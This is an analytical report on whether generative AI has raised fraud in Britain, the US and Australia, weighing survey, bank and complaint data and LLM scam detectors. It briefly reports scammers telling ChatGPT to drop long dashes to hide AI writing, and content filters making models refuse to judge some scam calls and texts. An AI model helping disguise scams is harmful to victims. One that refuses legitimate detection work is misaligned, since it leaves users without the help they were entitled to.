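| March 2025 | 8.6 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| June 2026 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 3.5 |

"Other fraud" covers consumer and retail fraud (such as goods that never arrive), advance-fee fraud, and less common types such as investment and charity fraud. It is the survey's closest measure of scams. Several of these figures come from subtracting rounded totals, so a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 is not meaningful. The number of incidents has risen by 34% since 2017, but there were fewer adults then, so the rate per adult has risen less. If the adult population was 5% smaller in 2017, the rate has risen by about 27%.

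Fraud was slightly less common overall in the March 2024 survey than in the March 2017 survey. The later survey covered crimes between about April 2022 and February 2024, and ChatGPT was available for more than half of that time, so its first year brought no visible rise in total fraud. But bank and credit account fraud had fallen by about a quarter since 2017, while other fraud had risen by about half. The survey can't show when other fraud rose, because the pandemic stopped face-to-face interviews and there are no estimates for the years to March 2021 and March 2022. Some of the growth may date from the lockdowns, when people shopped online more.

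Both kinds of fraud rose sharply the next year. Consumer and retail fraud grew by 23% to about 1.1 million incidents, or 2.2 per 100 adults, according to the Office for National Statistics. Subtracting that figure from the total for other fraud leaves about 600,000 incidents of advance-fee, investment and similar fraud, or 1.2 per 100 adults.

Since then, other fraud has stayed at roughly the same level. The total rose 11% in the latest year because bank and credit account fraud rose 13%. Over the same year, the survey found 29% more incidents of unauthorised access to personal information. Such access could have given fraudsters some of the details they used, but the survey data don't link the two crimes.

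An increase in bank and credit account fraud leaves far fewer victims out of pocket than an equal increase in consumer and retail fraud. In the year to March 2025, victims who lost money got all of it back in 85% of bank and credit account frauds, but in only 48% of consumer and retail frauds and 40% of other frauds. Most losses were also small. The victim lost less than £250 in 70% of the incidents that involved a loss, and £10,000 or more in only 1%.

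### What British banks recorded

Bank records cover the years that the survey missed. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) has comparable figures from 2020 onwards for authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which the victim makes the transfer herself. Its figures for unauthorised fraud, almost all of it on payment cards, go back further.

| Year | APP cases | APP losses | Average APP loss | Unauthorised cases | Unauthorised losses | Card fraud per £100 spent |
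| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 154,614 | £420.7m | £2,721 | 2.91m | £783.8m | 7.6p |
| 2021 | 195,996 | £583.2m | £2,976 | 2.91m | £730.4m | 6.3p |
| 2022 | 207,372 | £485.2m | £2,340 | 2.78m | £726.9m | 6.0p |
| 2023 | 232,427 | £459.7m | £1,978 | 2.73m | £708.7m | 5.8p |
| 2024 | 231,474 | £484.0m | £2,091 | 3.44m | £744.2m | 6.0p |
| 2025 | 248,070 | £576.4m | £2,324 | 3.81m | £703.4m | 5.7p |

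APP cases rose by 60% in five years, but the money lost fell by about a fifth between 2021 and 2023 and then rose almost back to its peak. Adjusted for inflation, losses in 2025 were further below the 2021 level than the table shows. The figures include businesses, but losses from personal accounts followed the same pattern, at £505.9 million in 2021 and £500.8 million in 2025.

Card fraud has become more common but takes a smaller share of spending. The number of cases rose by 40% between 2023 and 2025, and nearly all of the increase came from criminals using stolen card details to buy things remotely. The number of cards in issue grew by only 5%, which explains little of the rise. But the average loss on a defrauded card had fallen to £158, from £410 in 2015, and people were spending more on their cards. As a result, fraud took 5.7p of every £100 spent in 2025, down from 8.4p in 2016. The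 number of cases is the better guide to how likely a card is to be defrauded, though the share of spending is more useful to a bank that has to cover the losses.

Some of these card frauds involve a scam. Banks often text customers a one-time passcode to confirm an online purchase, and UK Finance reports that criminals commonly trick people into revealing it. Because the criminal then makes the payment, the bank records it as unauthorised fraud even though the victim handed over the code. More persuasive scams could therefore increase card fraud too, but the published figures don't separate these cases from those where the criminal bought stolen card numbers.

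UK Finance counts accounts and cards rather than people, so a thief who uses two cards belonging to the same woman creates two cases. The report's foreword gives the 2025 total as eight people a minute, but the figure is about eight cases a minute. Banks also record a scam when they confirm it, and victims of investment and romance scams may take years to realise what happened, so some cases in the 2025 total began well before that year.

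Later corrections can also erase a trend. Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* (2025) reported that APP cases had fallen by 20% in 2024, which would have meant about 186,000 cases. UK Finance attributed the fall to better detection technology and growing public awareness. It now gives 231,474 cases for 2024, almost exactly the same as in 2023, so the reported fall did not happen.

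Fraud attempts seem to have grown much faster than successful scams. BioCatch, a company that helps banks detect fraud, recorded 62% more scam attempts at nine British financial institutions in 2025, while cases of authorised push payment (APP) fraud across the industry rose by 7%. If both figures applied to the same customers, the share of attempts that succeeded would have fallen by about a third. However, some of the increase in recorded attempts may reflect better detection.

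In the first half of 2026, unauthorised fraud cases in the UK fell by 17% compared with a year earlier, to 1.64 million, while authorised push payment (APP) fraud cases rose by 25% to 138,345, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Advance-fee cases more than doubled.

Timing may explain why unauthorised cases fell in early 2026 while the crime survey found more bank and credit account fraud in its latest year. The survey interviewed people between July 2025 and June 2026 about the 12 months before their interview, so their answers centre on about the middle of 2025. UK Finance also recorded an 11% rise in unauthorised cases for 2025 as a whole. If the fall in early 2026 is real and lasts, it should appear in the survey over the following year.

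### Complaints in the United States

Americans reported losing about $16 billion to fraud in 2025, a record and about 25% more than in 2024, according to the FTC. Lois Greisman, an FTC official, told Congress that reported losses had risen nearly 430% since 2020, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*. That implies reported losses of about $3 billion in 2020.

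The annual increases had different causes. In 2024, the number of fraud reports stayed at about 2.6 million, but the share of people who said they had lost money jumped from 27% to 38%, according to the FTC's first release for that year. The number of people reporting a loss therefore grew by about 40%. Total losses grew by only 25%, so the average reported loss fell by about a tenth. Fraudsters may have succeeded more often, but the share would also rise if people became less likely to report scams they had seen through and more likely to report ones that cost them money.

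The number of fraud reports also rose in 2025. *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026) puts the total at more than 3 million. Some of this growth may not reflect more fraud, because the FTC's database includes complaints from other organisations and gained new sources in 2025. The FTC also revises its totals, and it raised its figure for 2024 losses from $12.5 billion to $12.8 billion. Using the earlier figure makes the 2025 increase in losses look like 28% instead of 25%.

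Very large losses strongly affect the total. The FTC counts loss reports from people aged 60 and over by the amount lost.

| Amount lost | Reports in 2020 | Reports in 2024 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under $10,000 | 60,930 | 84,776 | +39% |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 6,965 | 19,679 | +183% |
| Over $100,000 | 1,136 | 5,125 | +351% |

The number of six-figure losses reported by older people rose again in 2025, to 6,769, according to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026). These made up 6% of older people's loss reports and 70% of the amount lost. Their average size stayed at a little over $300,000, but there were about 1,600 more of them than in 2024. The additional reports added nearly $500 million, roughly three-quarters of the increase in what older people reported losing. The number of older people reporting any loss rose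 by about 12%, less than half as fast as the total they reported losing.

The median loss among older people rose from $650 in 2023 to $900 in 2024, so the growth was not confined to extreme cases. Under the labour argument, the median should have fallen, because cheaper conversation should make it worthwhile to pursue people with less to lose. The FTC cautions that the median also changes when people report a different mix of frauds.

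Complaints probably over-represent large losses, because someone who loses her savings has a much stronger reason to file one than someone who loses $40 on a pair of shoes. In 2024, 13% of Americans who told the FTC they had lost money had lost $10,000 or more. In the British survey, only 1% of incidents with a loss involved £10,000 or more. The comparison is imperfect, since the two countries have different kinds of fraud and the British figure includes many small card frauds.

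The FBI's internet crime centre recorded losses of $20.9 billion in 2025, up 26%. That growth rate is similar to the FTC's, but the two are not fully independent because the FTC's database includes some of the same complaints. The FBI's total also includes business losses.

Javelin Strategy & Research, which surveys American consumers about fraud, found instead that scam losses declined. A consumer survey can count victims who never complain, so it avoids the main weakness of the official totals. But a sample of a few thousand adults might include nobody who lost $100,000, so the survey may miss the rare, large losses that make up most of those totals. Smaller scams could therefore have become less costly while very large losses grew, with the survey capturing mainly the first change and the official totals mainly the second.

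### Estimates of unreported losses

The FTC's estimates of what Americans lost in 2024, from $31.3 billion to $195.9 billion, differ only in how they treat losses of $10,000 or more. For the upper estimate, which is about 15 times the reported amount, the FTC divides losses of under $1,000 by its 2.0% reporting rate and all larger ones by 6.7%:

$154 million / 0.020 + $12.6 billion / 0.067 = about $196 billion

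For the lower estimate, it leaves losses of $10,000 or more as reported:

$154 million / 0.020 + $791 million / 0.067 + $11.8 billion = about $31.3 billion

If complaints covered half of the money in these large losses, the total would be about $43 billion. The upper estimate is therefore right only if people who lose $50,000 are almost as unlikely to complain as people who lose $2,000. That is possible, since shame may stop some people with large losses from complaining.

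Adjusting for unreported fraud in this way cannot reveal a trend that isn't already in the complaints. If victims of large losses became more willing to complain, the upper estimate would rise even if the amount of fraud stayed the same.

The estimates for people aged 60 and over show how hard such figures are to compare. The FTC estimated that this group lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion in 2024, and between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion in 2025. The upper figure rose by 47%, while older people's reported losses rose by 25%. The two figures draw on different complaints, so the gap doesn't show that hidden fraud grew faster than reported fraud. In 2024, the reported total left out people who gave no age and all complaints from the FBI. For its estimate, the FTC included some of the FBI's complaints and assumed that people who gave no age were as old, on average, as others with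 similar losses.

*The Scam Economy* (2026), by the advocacy group Consumer Federation of America, puts the true cost of scams at no less than $119 billion a year, about seven times the losses the FBI recorded for 2024. The estimate is based on that year's FBI complaints and research on how many victims report fraud. It falls within the FTC's range for Americans of all ages, but this is weak confirmation because both calculations start with complaints and multiply them by an uncertain amount.

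Britain has a similar gap between recorded and estimated costs. The Home Office estimated that fraud cost individuals £9.2 billion in the year to March 2024. UK Finance's members recorded losses of about £1.2 billion in each of 2023 and 2024, including some losses by businesses. The Home Office's figure covers economic and social costs, so it should be higher than the amount stolen even if banks knew about every fraud.

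### Conflicting trends in Australia

In Australia, the Bureau of Statistics' household survey shows a recent fall in scams, while Voce and Morgan's survey of online panels shows a rise. The household survey is better evidence about the whole population because its sample is more representative. But it also counts people who lost nothing, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that fewer people lost money.

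A fall in fraud in Australia would be strong evidence against the idea that cheap AI must raise fraud everywhere, because Australians have the same AI tools as Britons and face many of the same international scammers. AI could still be helping scammers, though, if Australian banks and phone companies improved their defences faster.

Britain, the United States and Australia are mainly English-speaking, so their figures can't show whether LLMs have increased fraud in countries that used to be protected because few fraudsters knew the language. Fraud against Icelandic speakers, for example, could have grown quickly without affecting these totals.

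### When the increases began

The table compares the latest annual figures with those from 2022, the last year before ChatGPT was widely available, or from the nearest year with a suitable figure. The money totals are not adjusted for inflation.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Change | Problems with the comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud incidents per 100 adults, England and Wales | 6.5 (year to March 2024) | 9.2 (year to June 2026) | About +40% | Earlier survey already includes crimes after ChatGPT |
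| The same, without bank and credit account fraud | 2.8 (year to March 2024) | 3.5 (year to June 2026) | About +25% | Both figures come from subtracting rounded totals |
| APP cases, UK | 207,372 (2022) | 248,070 (2025) | +20% | Counts accounts; subject to revision |
| APP losses, UK | £485.2m (2022) | £576.4m (2025) | +19% | Some scams began years before banks recorded them |
| Unauthorised fraud cases, UK | 2.78m (2022) | 3.81m (2025) | +37% | Counts cards and accounts, not people |
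| Card fraud per £100 spent, UK | 6.0p (2022) | 5.7p (2025) | −5% | Measures money, not the number of victims |
| Losses reported to the FTC, all ages | $10bn (2023) | About $16bn (2025) | About +60% | New data sources in 2025; depends on who complains |
| Losses reported to the FTC, ages 60 and over | $1.6bn (2022) | $3.0bn (2025) | +88% | Over half of reports give no age |
| Losses reported to the FBI | $16.6bn (2024) | $20.9bn (2025) | +26% | Includes businesses; overlaps with the FTC's data |
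| People who responded to a scam, Australia | 3.1% (2023–24) | 2.7% (2024–25) | −13% | Includes people who lost nothing |
| Online fraud and scam victims, Australia | 9.7% (2024) | 11.1% (2025) | +14% | Sample comes from online panels |

Scams were growing faster in percentage terms before ChatGPT than after it. APP cases rose by an average of 16% a year between 2020 and 2022, and by 6% a year between 2022 and 2025. Older Americans' reported losses grew by about 63% a year in the first period and 23% a year in the second, but in dollars they rose by about half a billion a year in both periods.

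These comparisons depend on the starting point. In 2020, the pandemic was changing how people shopped, worked and socialised, which may have given fraudsters an unusual number of new victims online. Growth could have slowed after that even if AI was adding victims.

Unauthorised fraud in Britain followed the opposite pattern: the number of cases fell gradually until 2023, then rose by 26% in 2024 and a further 11% in 2025. The crime survey also shows a large rise in bank and credit account fraud at about this time. Unauthorised fraud changed direction more clearly than any other British series after generative AI became common, although most of these frauds involve no conversation with the victim.

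APP fraud may have accelerated more recently. Combining UK Finance's annual and half-yearly figures gives about 111,000 cases in the first half of 2025, 137,000 in the second half and 138,000 in the first half of 2026. Losses in the same periods were about £259 million, £317 million and £316 million. Almost all of the 25% annual increase in cases announced for early 2026 therefore came from a jump in late 2025, after which cases and losses levelled off. Christmas shopping may have contributed to the jump, and later revisions could change its size.

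## How much of the rise is due to AI?

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) contains the bureau's first count of AI-related complaints. Its internet crime centre received 22,364 of them in 2025 (2.2% of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of all losses). Investment scams accounted for $632 million of those AI-related losses.

Total losses reported to the centre rose by about $4.3 billion that year. Even if all the losses in AI-related complaints were new, AI would account for only about a fifth of the rise.

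### What the FBI counted

The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related if it mentions artificial intelligence, even without evidence that the scammer used AI.

Victims can easily miss a scammer's use of AI. A woman who spends two months texting a fake boyfriend has no way of knowing whether a person or an AI wrote his messages. The marketing news site PPC Land concludes that the FBI's figure is almost certainly too low. The FBI makes a similar argument about investment scams, saying the gap between total losses of more than $8 billion and the $632 million linked to AI shows that "many victims do not realize the extent AI may be involved". But the gap would look the same if most investment scammers didn't use AI.

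Victims can also report AI when none was used. A complaint would count as AI-related if a fake investment platform advertised "AI trading", or if the victim mistook a human caller for a machine, as listeners often did in the small scam-call experiment. The label also covers problems other than consumer fraud, including 763 complaints of harassment or stalking and $30 million that businesses lost to email fraud.

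The figures by crime type suggest that victims mostly report AI they can see or hear about. AI-related complaints account for 7.3% of investment losses but only 2.0% of romance losses, although romance scams depend on the kind of conversation that LLMs are good at. Victims may later suspect that a video of a celebrity recommending shares was a deepfake, but they have little evidence of whether AI wrote a well-written text message.

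The true amount could therefore be several times larger. The table shows what that would imply. The last column assumes that only half the money counts towards the rise, because scammers would have taken some of it without AI and were already using AI in 2024.

| Losses in AI-related scams, 2025 | Share of all losses | Share of the rise if all of it is new | Share of the rise if half is new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
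| $0.9 billion (as reported) | 4% | 21% | 10% |
| $2.7 billion (three times) | 13% | 63% | 31% |
| $4.5 billion (five times) | 21% | 104% | 52% |

There is no good evidence for choosing one row over another. If any use of AI counts, even five times may be too low. The FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost victims $7.2 billion, to criminal groups in Southeast Asia. The insiders from scam compounds there said workers used ChatGPT every day. But a worker who uses ChatGPT to correct his grammar might have taken the same money without it.

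### Which British scams grew

British bank data allow a different test, because AI should help some scams more than others. UK Finance divides APP fraud into eight types. In "malicious payee" scams, the victim pays the person she meant to pay, but that person is a fraudster. In "malicious redirection" scams, she means to pay someone genuine, such as her builder, but a fraudster diverts the money.

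| Type of scam | Losses in 2020 | Losses in 2022 | Losses in 2025 | Change in cases, 2022–2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Malicious payee* | | | | |
| Investment | £109.4m | £114.1m | £221.5m | +48% |
| Purchase | £51.1m | £67.0m | £118.1m | +50% |
| Advance-fee | £22.2m | £32.2m | £58.4m | −12% |
| Romance | £17.8m | £31.3m | £39.2m | +74% |
| *Malicious redirection* | | | | |
| Bank or police impersonation | £90.9m | £109.8m | £55.5m | −65% |
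| Invoice | £68.8m | £49.5m | £41.3m | −31% |
| Other impersonation | £55.8m | £67.8m | £36.9m | −35% |
| Chief executive impersonation | £4.8m | £13.4m | £5.6m | −54% |

Losses to all four malicious payee scams were the highest since comparable records began in 2020, while losses to invoice scams, bank and police impersonation, and other impersonation were the lowest.

The growth in romance and investment scams fits the prediction that making conversation cheaper would most help scams that need a lot of it. The average romance loss also fell, from about £8,600 in 2022 to £6,200 in 2025, as expected if scammers now find it worthwhile to pursue people with less to lose. But the average investment loss rose from about £11,300 to £14,900, which does not follow from the same argument.

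Impersonation scams became less common, contrary to what many warnings about AI would suggest. If cloned voices and flawless emails had made fraudsters more convincing, and nothing else had changed, these scams should have increased. In 2025, banks recorded only 197 cases of chief executive impersonation, the type of scam that hit Arup.

British banks now check whether the name a customer enters matches the name on the receiving account, and they show warnings before a payment goes through. UK Finance says these measures may help catch redirection scams, since a fraudster posing as a builder usually can't supply an account in the builder's name. They are less effective against fake investment firms, because the victim already believes in the firm and tends to ignore the warning. Investment scammers also often start with small payments that look normal to the bank.

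These controls could have produced the whole pattern without AI, by reducing impersonation directly and perhaps leading fraudsters to switch to scams that still worked. The timing is consistent with this. Cases of bank and police impersonation fell by 42% in 2022, almost all of it before ChatGPT appeared, and invoice scams have declined every year since 2020.

American complaints also suggest local conditions matter. Complaints to the FBI about government impersonation rose 87% in 2025, and losses nearly doubled to $798 million. Scammers had the same AI tools in both countries, so AI alone can't explain why impersonation rose in the United States but fell in the other country.

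Late discovery also makes the British figures harder to interpret. Some of the record losses in 2025 may come from scams that began before scammers had LLMs, though UK Finance doubts that this explains the whole increase. The delay could also hide an effect of AI, since banks may not learn of some 2025 scams until 2027 or later.

### Growth that began before ChatGPT

Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022 and $20.9 billion in 2025. They grew by an average of 57% a year before ChatGPT was widely available and 27% a year afterwards.

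Estimating AI's contribution from this trend requires guessing how much losses would have risen without AI. If losses had kept rising by the same number of dollars each year as in 2020–2022, they would have reached about $19.5 billion in 2025, $1.4 billion below the actual total. If they had kept rising by the same percentage, they would have reached about $40 billion. AI can therefore appear responsible for a modest increase or for none, depending on which projection is used.

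British romance and purchase scams had also been growing before LLMs could have had much effect. Between 2020 and 2022, romance scam cases rose by 57% and purchase scam cases by 39%. A good explanation of the long-term rise has to account for this earlier growth too.

### Rival causes

Cryptocurrency is one possible cause of the rise other than AI. It lets victims send large sums abroad quickly, and the payments are hard to reverse. Complaints to the FBI that mention cryptocurrency account for $11.4 billion of the losses in 2025, and for about $2 billion of that year's $4.3 billion rise. However, losses in complaints that didn't mention it grew faster, by about 30% compared with 22%. The effects of cryptocurrency and AI are also hard to separate, because cryptocurrency features in 74% of the losses in AI-related complaints.

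According to AARP, an American organisation for older people, investment scams were also the costliest category in the FTC's data, at $7.9 billion in 2025. These scams often involve cryptocurrency.

Social media advertising is another possible cause of the rise. The Consumer Federation of America cites FTC data showing that losses to scams on social media have grown eightfold since 2020, compared with roughly fivefold for all fraud reported to the FTC. Its press release *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) also cites a Reuters investigation of internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In those documents, Meta projected that adverts for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion. Scammers can use targeted adverts to reach people who are likely to respond, so they waste less effort on everyone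 else.

The British data give less support to the idea that online platforms explain the recent rise. Victims traced 78% of APP cases to online sources in 2022 and 66% in 2025. The share with no known source rose from 1% to 11%, but even if all of those cases began online, the online share would be about the same as in 2022. Online platforms may explain why there are so many scams, but not why the number has risen since 2022.

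The effect of scam compounds is harder to separate from that of AI, because forced labour also lowers the cost of talking to victims. If losses kept rising after governments shut compounds down, that would suggest that AI was contributing, although the operators might have moved elsewhere.

Instant payments give banks little time to stop a scam, but Britain has had them since 2008, and their share of APP losses fell from 87% in 2022 to 80% in 2025. Losses through international payments rose from £24.7 million to £69.6 million over the same period, which accounts for about half of the total increase in APP losses. Since October 2024, British rules have required banks to reimburse many scam payments within the UK, but not those sent abroad. This gives banks a stronger reason to block domestic payments, which may have pushed fraudsters towards foreign accounts. But international losses had already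 nearly doubled in 2024, when the rules applied for only the last three months.

Economic insecurity could make people more willing to trust a fake job offer or a suspiciously cheap product. Employment-scam complaints to the FBI rose from 15,443 in 2023 to 24,688 in 2025, and losses rose fivefold to $363 million. AI could also have contributed, since fake recruiters rely on conversation, which AI can generate. Insecurity is a weaker explanation for investment scams. The average reported loss there was about $118,000, and most people who lose that much had savings or could borrow.

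Changes in reporting affect some of the figures. People aged 60 and over made 1% of the phishing complaints to the FBI in 2023 and 25% in 2025. Their complaints rose from 2,856 to 48,064, while the total for all ages fell by more than a third. Scammers almost certainly targeted older people in 2023 too, so the increase is more likely due to a change in how the FBI collects ages or classifies complaints. The FBI also recorded a 59% rise in older people's losses in 2025, while the FTC recorded only 25%.

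In Britain, reimbursement gives victims a reason to report small losses. Victims of purchase scams got back 57% of the money they lost in 2022 and 78% in 2025. Someone who loses £60 on fake concert tickets is more likely to ring her bank if she expects a refund.

Several of these causes can reinforce one another, so their contributions don't have to add up to 100%. Suppose AI doubles the number of people a scammer can persuade, and cryptocurrency doubles the share of them whose money he can collect. Together they raise the number of victims from 100 to 400. Without AI there would have been 200, so AI is responsible for 200 of the 300 extra victims. By the same reasoning, so is cryptocurrency. It makes more sense to ask how many fewer victims there would have been without AI than to divide the rise into shares.

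### Three popular figures

The consultancy Deloitte predicted that generative AI could enable US fraud losses to reach $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. The $40 billion appears to include fraud that doesn't involve AI, though people sometimes cite it as a forecast of AI fraud. The 2023 figure is close to the FBI's total of $12.5 billion for all internet crime that year.

Deloitte scored each of the FBI's 26 crime types for "generative AI fraud risk", then assigned growth rates based on past trends and its own experts' opinions. Deloitte therefore assumed AI's effect in its forecast rather than measuring it. According to Biometric Update, Deloitte's conservative scenario put losses at about $22 billion.

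Total losses have so far grown almost fast enough to reach Deloitte's projected $40 billion. Steady growth from Deloitte's starting point would have brought them to about $22 billion in 2025, and the FBI recorded $20.9 billion. But reaching $40 billion wouldn't confirm that AI was the cause. Deloitte identified business email fraud as especially vulnerable and estimated that it could cost $11.5 billion by 2027 if criminals adopted AI aggressively. The FBI recorded $2.9 billion in losses from business email fraud in 2023 and $3.0 billion in 2025, so these losses would have to almost quadruple in two years to reach Deloitte's estimate.

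The claim that phishing rose by 1,265% after ChatGPT appeared comes from the email security company SlashNext (2023). It compared malicious emails over the 12 months from late 2022, and its chief executive said the timing was "not a coincidence". SlashNext promoted its AI product as a defence in the same press release.

Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on SlashNext's 2023 report on phishing* (2023) points out that SlashNext did not disclose how many emails it examined. Without that number, nobody can tell how much of the increase came from more phishing and how much from SlashNext scanning more emails. The reported increase also doesn't measure how many phishing emails got past filters or how many people lost money.

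Other counts show no lasting surge on that scale. The Anti-Phishing Working Group's (APWG) *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2025* gives 3.8 million attacks for 2025, about 1% more than in 2024. Its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* gives 425,808 for June 2026, the highest monthly figure since the 597,789 of April 2023. APWG may miss some attacks, because email systems sometimes stop people from forwarding phishing messages to it. These figures don't cover late 2022, when SlashNext's comparison starts, so they can't directly test the 1,265%.

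The Consumer Federation of America estimates that AI-enabled fraud cost Americans $6.3 billion in 2025. It multiplied the FBI's figure of $893 million by 7.1, based on a 2017 government survey in which about 14% of financial fraud victims reported the crime to law enforcement. The share of money reported is probably higher than the share of victims who report.

The federation got its $148.2 billion total by applying the same multiplier to all of the FBI's losses, so AI's share stays at 4.3% and the calculation adds no information about how often scammers use AI. The federation says in its press release that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion", but the $148.2 billion total already includes that money. Those losses may not be new either, since 2025 was the first year in which the FBI counted AI-enabled fraud.

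### How to isolate AI's effect

No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have isolated AI's effect on the number of fraud victims. The scams that Reddit users posted include no comparison group unaffected by AI, and Chainalysis compared scam operations that differed in size as well as in their use of AI.

Researchers could start by collecting chat logs from a random sample of victims and estimating how many of the scammers' messages an LLM wrote. They could train a detector on scam conversations from before ChatGPT, as others have done with spam. This would measure how often scammers used AI instead of relying on victims' guesses, but it wouldn't show how many victims the scammers would have found without AI.

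Comparing scam trends across languages could help show how much of the rise is due to AI. Early LLMs wrote English much better than Icelandic. If AI creates victims by letting scammers write in languages they don't know, scams against Icelandic speakers should rise faster than scams against English speakers once LLMs write Icelandic well.

Native speakers would first rate ordinary messages written by successive models to find when the models began to write each language well. Researchers would then compare fraud before and after that date, using the same survey questions. They would also track card fraud that involves no persuasion, to account for other changes in each country. The figures below are invented.

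| Victims per 100 adults | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scams, Icelandic speakers | 1.0 | 2.0 | +1.0 |
| Scams, English speakers | 2.5 | 3.0 | +0.5 |
| Card fraud, Icelandic speakers | 3.0 | 3.3 | +0.3 |
| Card fraud, English speakers | 4.0 | 4.2 | +0.2 |

Scams rose by 0.5 more among Icelandic speakers, but card fraud also rose by 0.1 more. The estimated effect is the difference:

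(1.0 − 0.5) − (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.4 extra victims per 100 adults

This estimate is credible only if the gaps between the two groups were stable before LLMs could write fluent Icelandic. Including many languages would make the test stronger, because LLMs became fluent in them at different times. A new banking rule might coincide with the date for one language, but it could hardly explain a rise in scams soon after each of a dozen dates.

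Practical problems would remain. Translation software had already weakened the language barrier, and many Icelanders could fall for a scam in English. Surveys would also need to be large, because at a rate of one victim per 100 adults, a survey of 5,000 people would find only about 50 victims. Bank records might work better if banks defined scams consistently.

The comparison would also miss any effect that AI has on both groups. If LLMs also made scams against English speakers more common, subtracting that increase would leave only the effect of removing the language barrier, which could be much smaller than AI's total effect.

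## Does AI also make fraud easier to stop?

A scam can fail at six points before the scammer has the money. The company that runs the AI model can refuse to help the scammer, a platform can reject the advert or message, and a phone company can block the call. The target can recognise the scam. The target's bank can stop the payment, and the receiving bank can freeze the account before the scammer moves the money on. AI could help stop scams at every point, but most studies test whether it can recognise a scam, not whether fewer people lose money.

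### Models, adverts and phone networks

Refusals by AI models protect few people as long as scammers can switch to another model. AI companies also close scammers' accounts, but large scam centres usually try to start again. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes scammers, probably in Cambodia, who told ChatGPT to leave out long dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much money closing accounts saves.

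Platforms can screen adverts before anyone sees them. In a test with one major platform, UK Finance found that sharing intelligence raised the detection of fraudulent adverts by 30%. The gain came from better information and may not have required better AI. Its effect on the number of fraudulent adverts that get through depends on how many the platform was already catching. If it had been catching 40%, it would now catch 52%, and a fifth fewer would get through. If it had been catching 10%, it would now catch 13%, and only about 3% fewer would get through.

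Screening adverts would mainly prevent small losses. Online sources account for 66% of British APP cases but only 32% of the money lost, whereas calls and texts account for 17% of cases and 28% of the money. Mobile networks have begun sending banks real-time signals about possible scams, which could show, for example, that a customer is on the phone to a stranger while making a large transfer. UK Finance gives no figure for the losses this has prevented.

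Security companies' lists of dangerous links miss many scams. Lu and Butler looked up 31,288 links from the scam texts on Reddit in VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of more than 70 security tools. None of the tools had ever analysed 22,344 of the links, and 64% of the rest had no flags from any tool. The sample makes filters look worse than they are, because people can only post texts that the filters didn't block. Still, scammers can evade these lists by repeatedly changing links, and AI makes it cheap to build new sites.

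### How well can LLMs recognise a scam?

An LLM can judge a message by its content, even if nobody has reported the link in it. Lu and Butler asked several models whether texts looked like scams. LLaMA 3.3 did best, missing 6.9% of scams and wrongly flagging 0.5% of genuine messages. GPT-5 missed 18.8% of scams. A model trained specifically to detect fraud wrongly flagged 60.2% of genuine messages, which would make it useless in practice.

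The models detected fake delivery and road-toll notices well but did poorly on romance scams and texts supposedly sent to a wrong number. These are the conversational scams that should benefit most from AI. Their first message may contain nothing suspicious, in which case no reader could identify it as fraud.

The false alarm rate would probably be higher than 0.5% in everyday use. The genuine messages came from a collection of chats about general topics, which are easier to tell from scams than real bank alerts. In *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (2026), ChatGPT-4 wrongly flagged 17.2% of legitimate messages. Giving it access to labelled examples of known scams cut this to 3.5% and the share of scams it missed from 7.3% to 5.8%.

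Detectors can also follow a conversation over time. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) describes one that writes a summary after the first three messages and then updates it. The detector compares who the sender claims to be with who they seem to be, and looks for signs such as secrecy, requests for money and attempts to move to another app. It checks every five messages if nothing seems wrong and every two if the threat is high.

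This detector correctly classified 97.8% of the 278 conversations in its main test. But it wrongly flagged 5 of 76 (6.6%) genuine chats that resembled scams. A dating app with that error rate would flag many honest people whose conversations involve money or moving to another app.

Content filters meant to make AI safer can also stop it from detecting scams. *Poster* (2026), a study of 100 Turkish phone calls, found that an LLM reading transcripts caught 98% of scams without a false alarm. Models that listened to the audio did worse, mainly because their filters blocked calls with swearing, threats or people posing as police. GPT-5 likewise refused to judge 3.5% of the scam texts in Lu and Butler's test.

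### Why false alarms limit detection

Suppose a bank handles a million payments and 1 in 2,000 is a scam. That makes 500 scams and 999,500 genuine payments. A filter that catches 95% of scams and wrongly flags 1% of genuine payments raises 475 correct alarms and 9,995 false ones. The share of alarms that are correct is

475 / (475 + 9,995) = 4.5%

The filter sounds accurate, but more than 95% of the customers it stops are making genuine payments. The table shows what would improve it.

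| Scams among payments checked | Scams caught | Genuine payments flagged | Alarms that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2,000 | 95% | 1% | 4.5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 100% | 1% | 4.8% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 32% |
| 1 in 50 | 95% | 1% | 66% |

If 1 in 2,000 payments were a scam, only about 1.3% of alarms would be correct, even with ChatGPT-4's improved error rates. Reducing false alarms would raise that share far more than catching every scam, which would hardly change it. Checking only payments that already look risky, such as large transfers to new accounts, would also help far more.

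Like Herley's scammer, the bank wastes effort on false positives. In the first row, there are about 21 false alarms for each scam caught. If each false alarm costs £10 in staff time, the bank spends about £210 on them per scam caught. That is worthwhile for an investment scam, where the average British loss is about £14,900, but not for £60 concert tickets. If an LLM could question the customer for 10p, the cost would fall to about £2. The bank could then check many more payments, although customers would be no more willing to put up with the checks.

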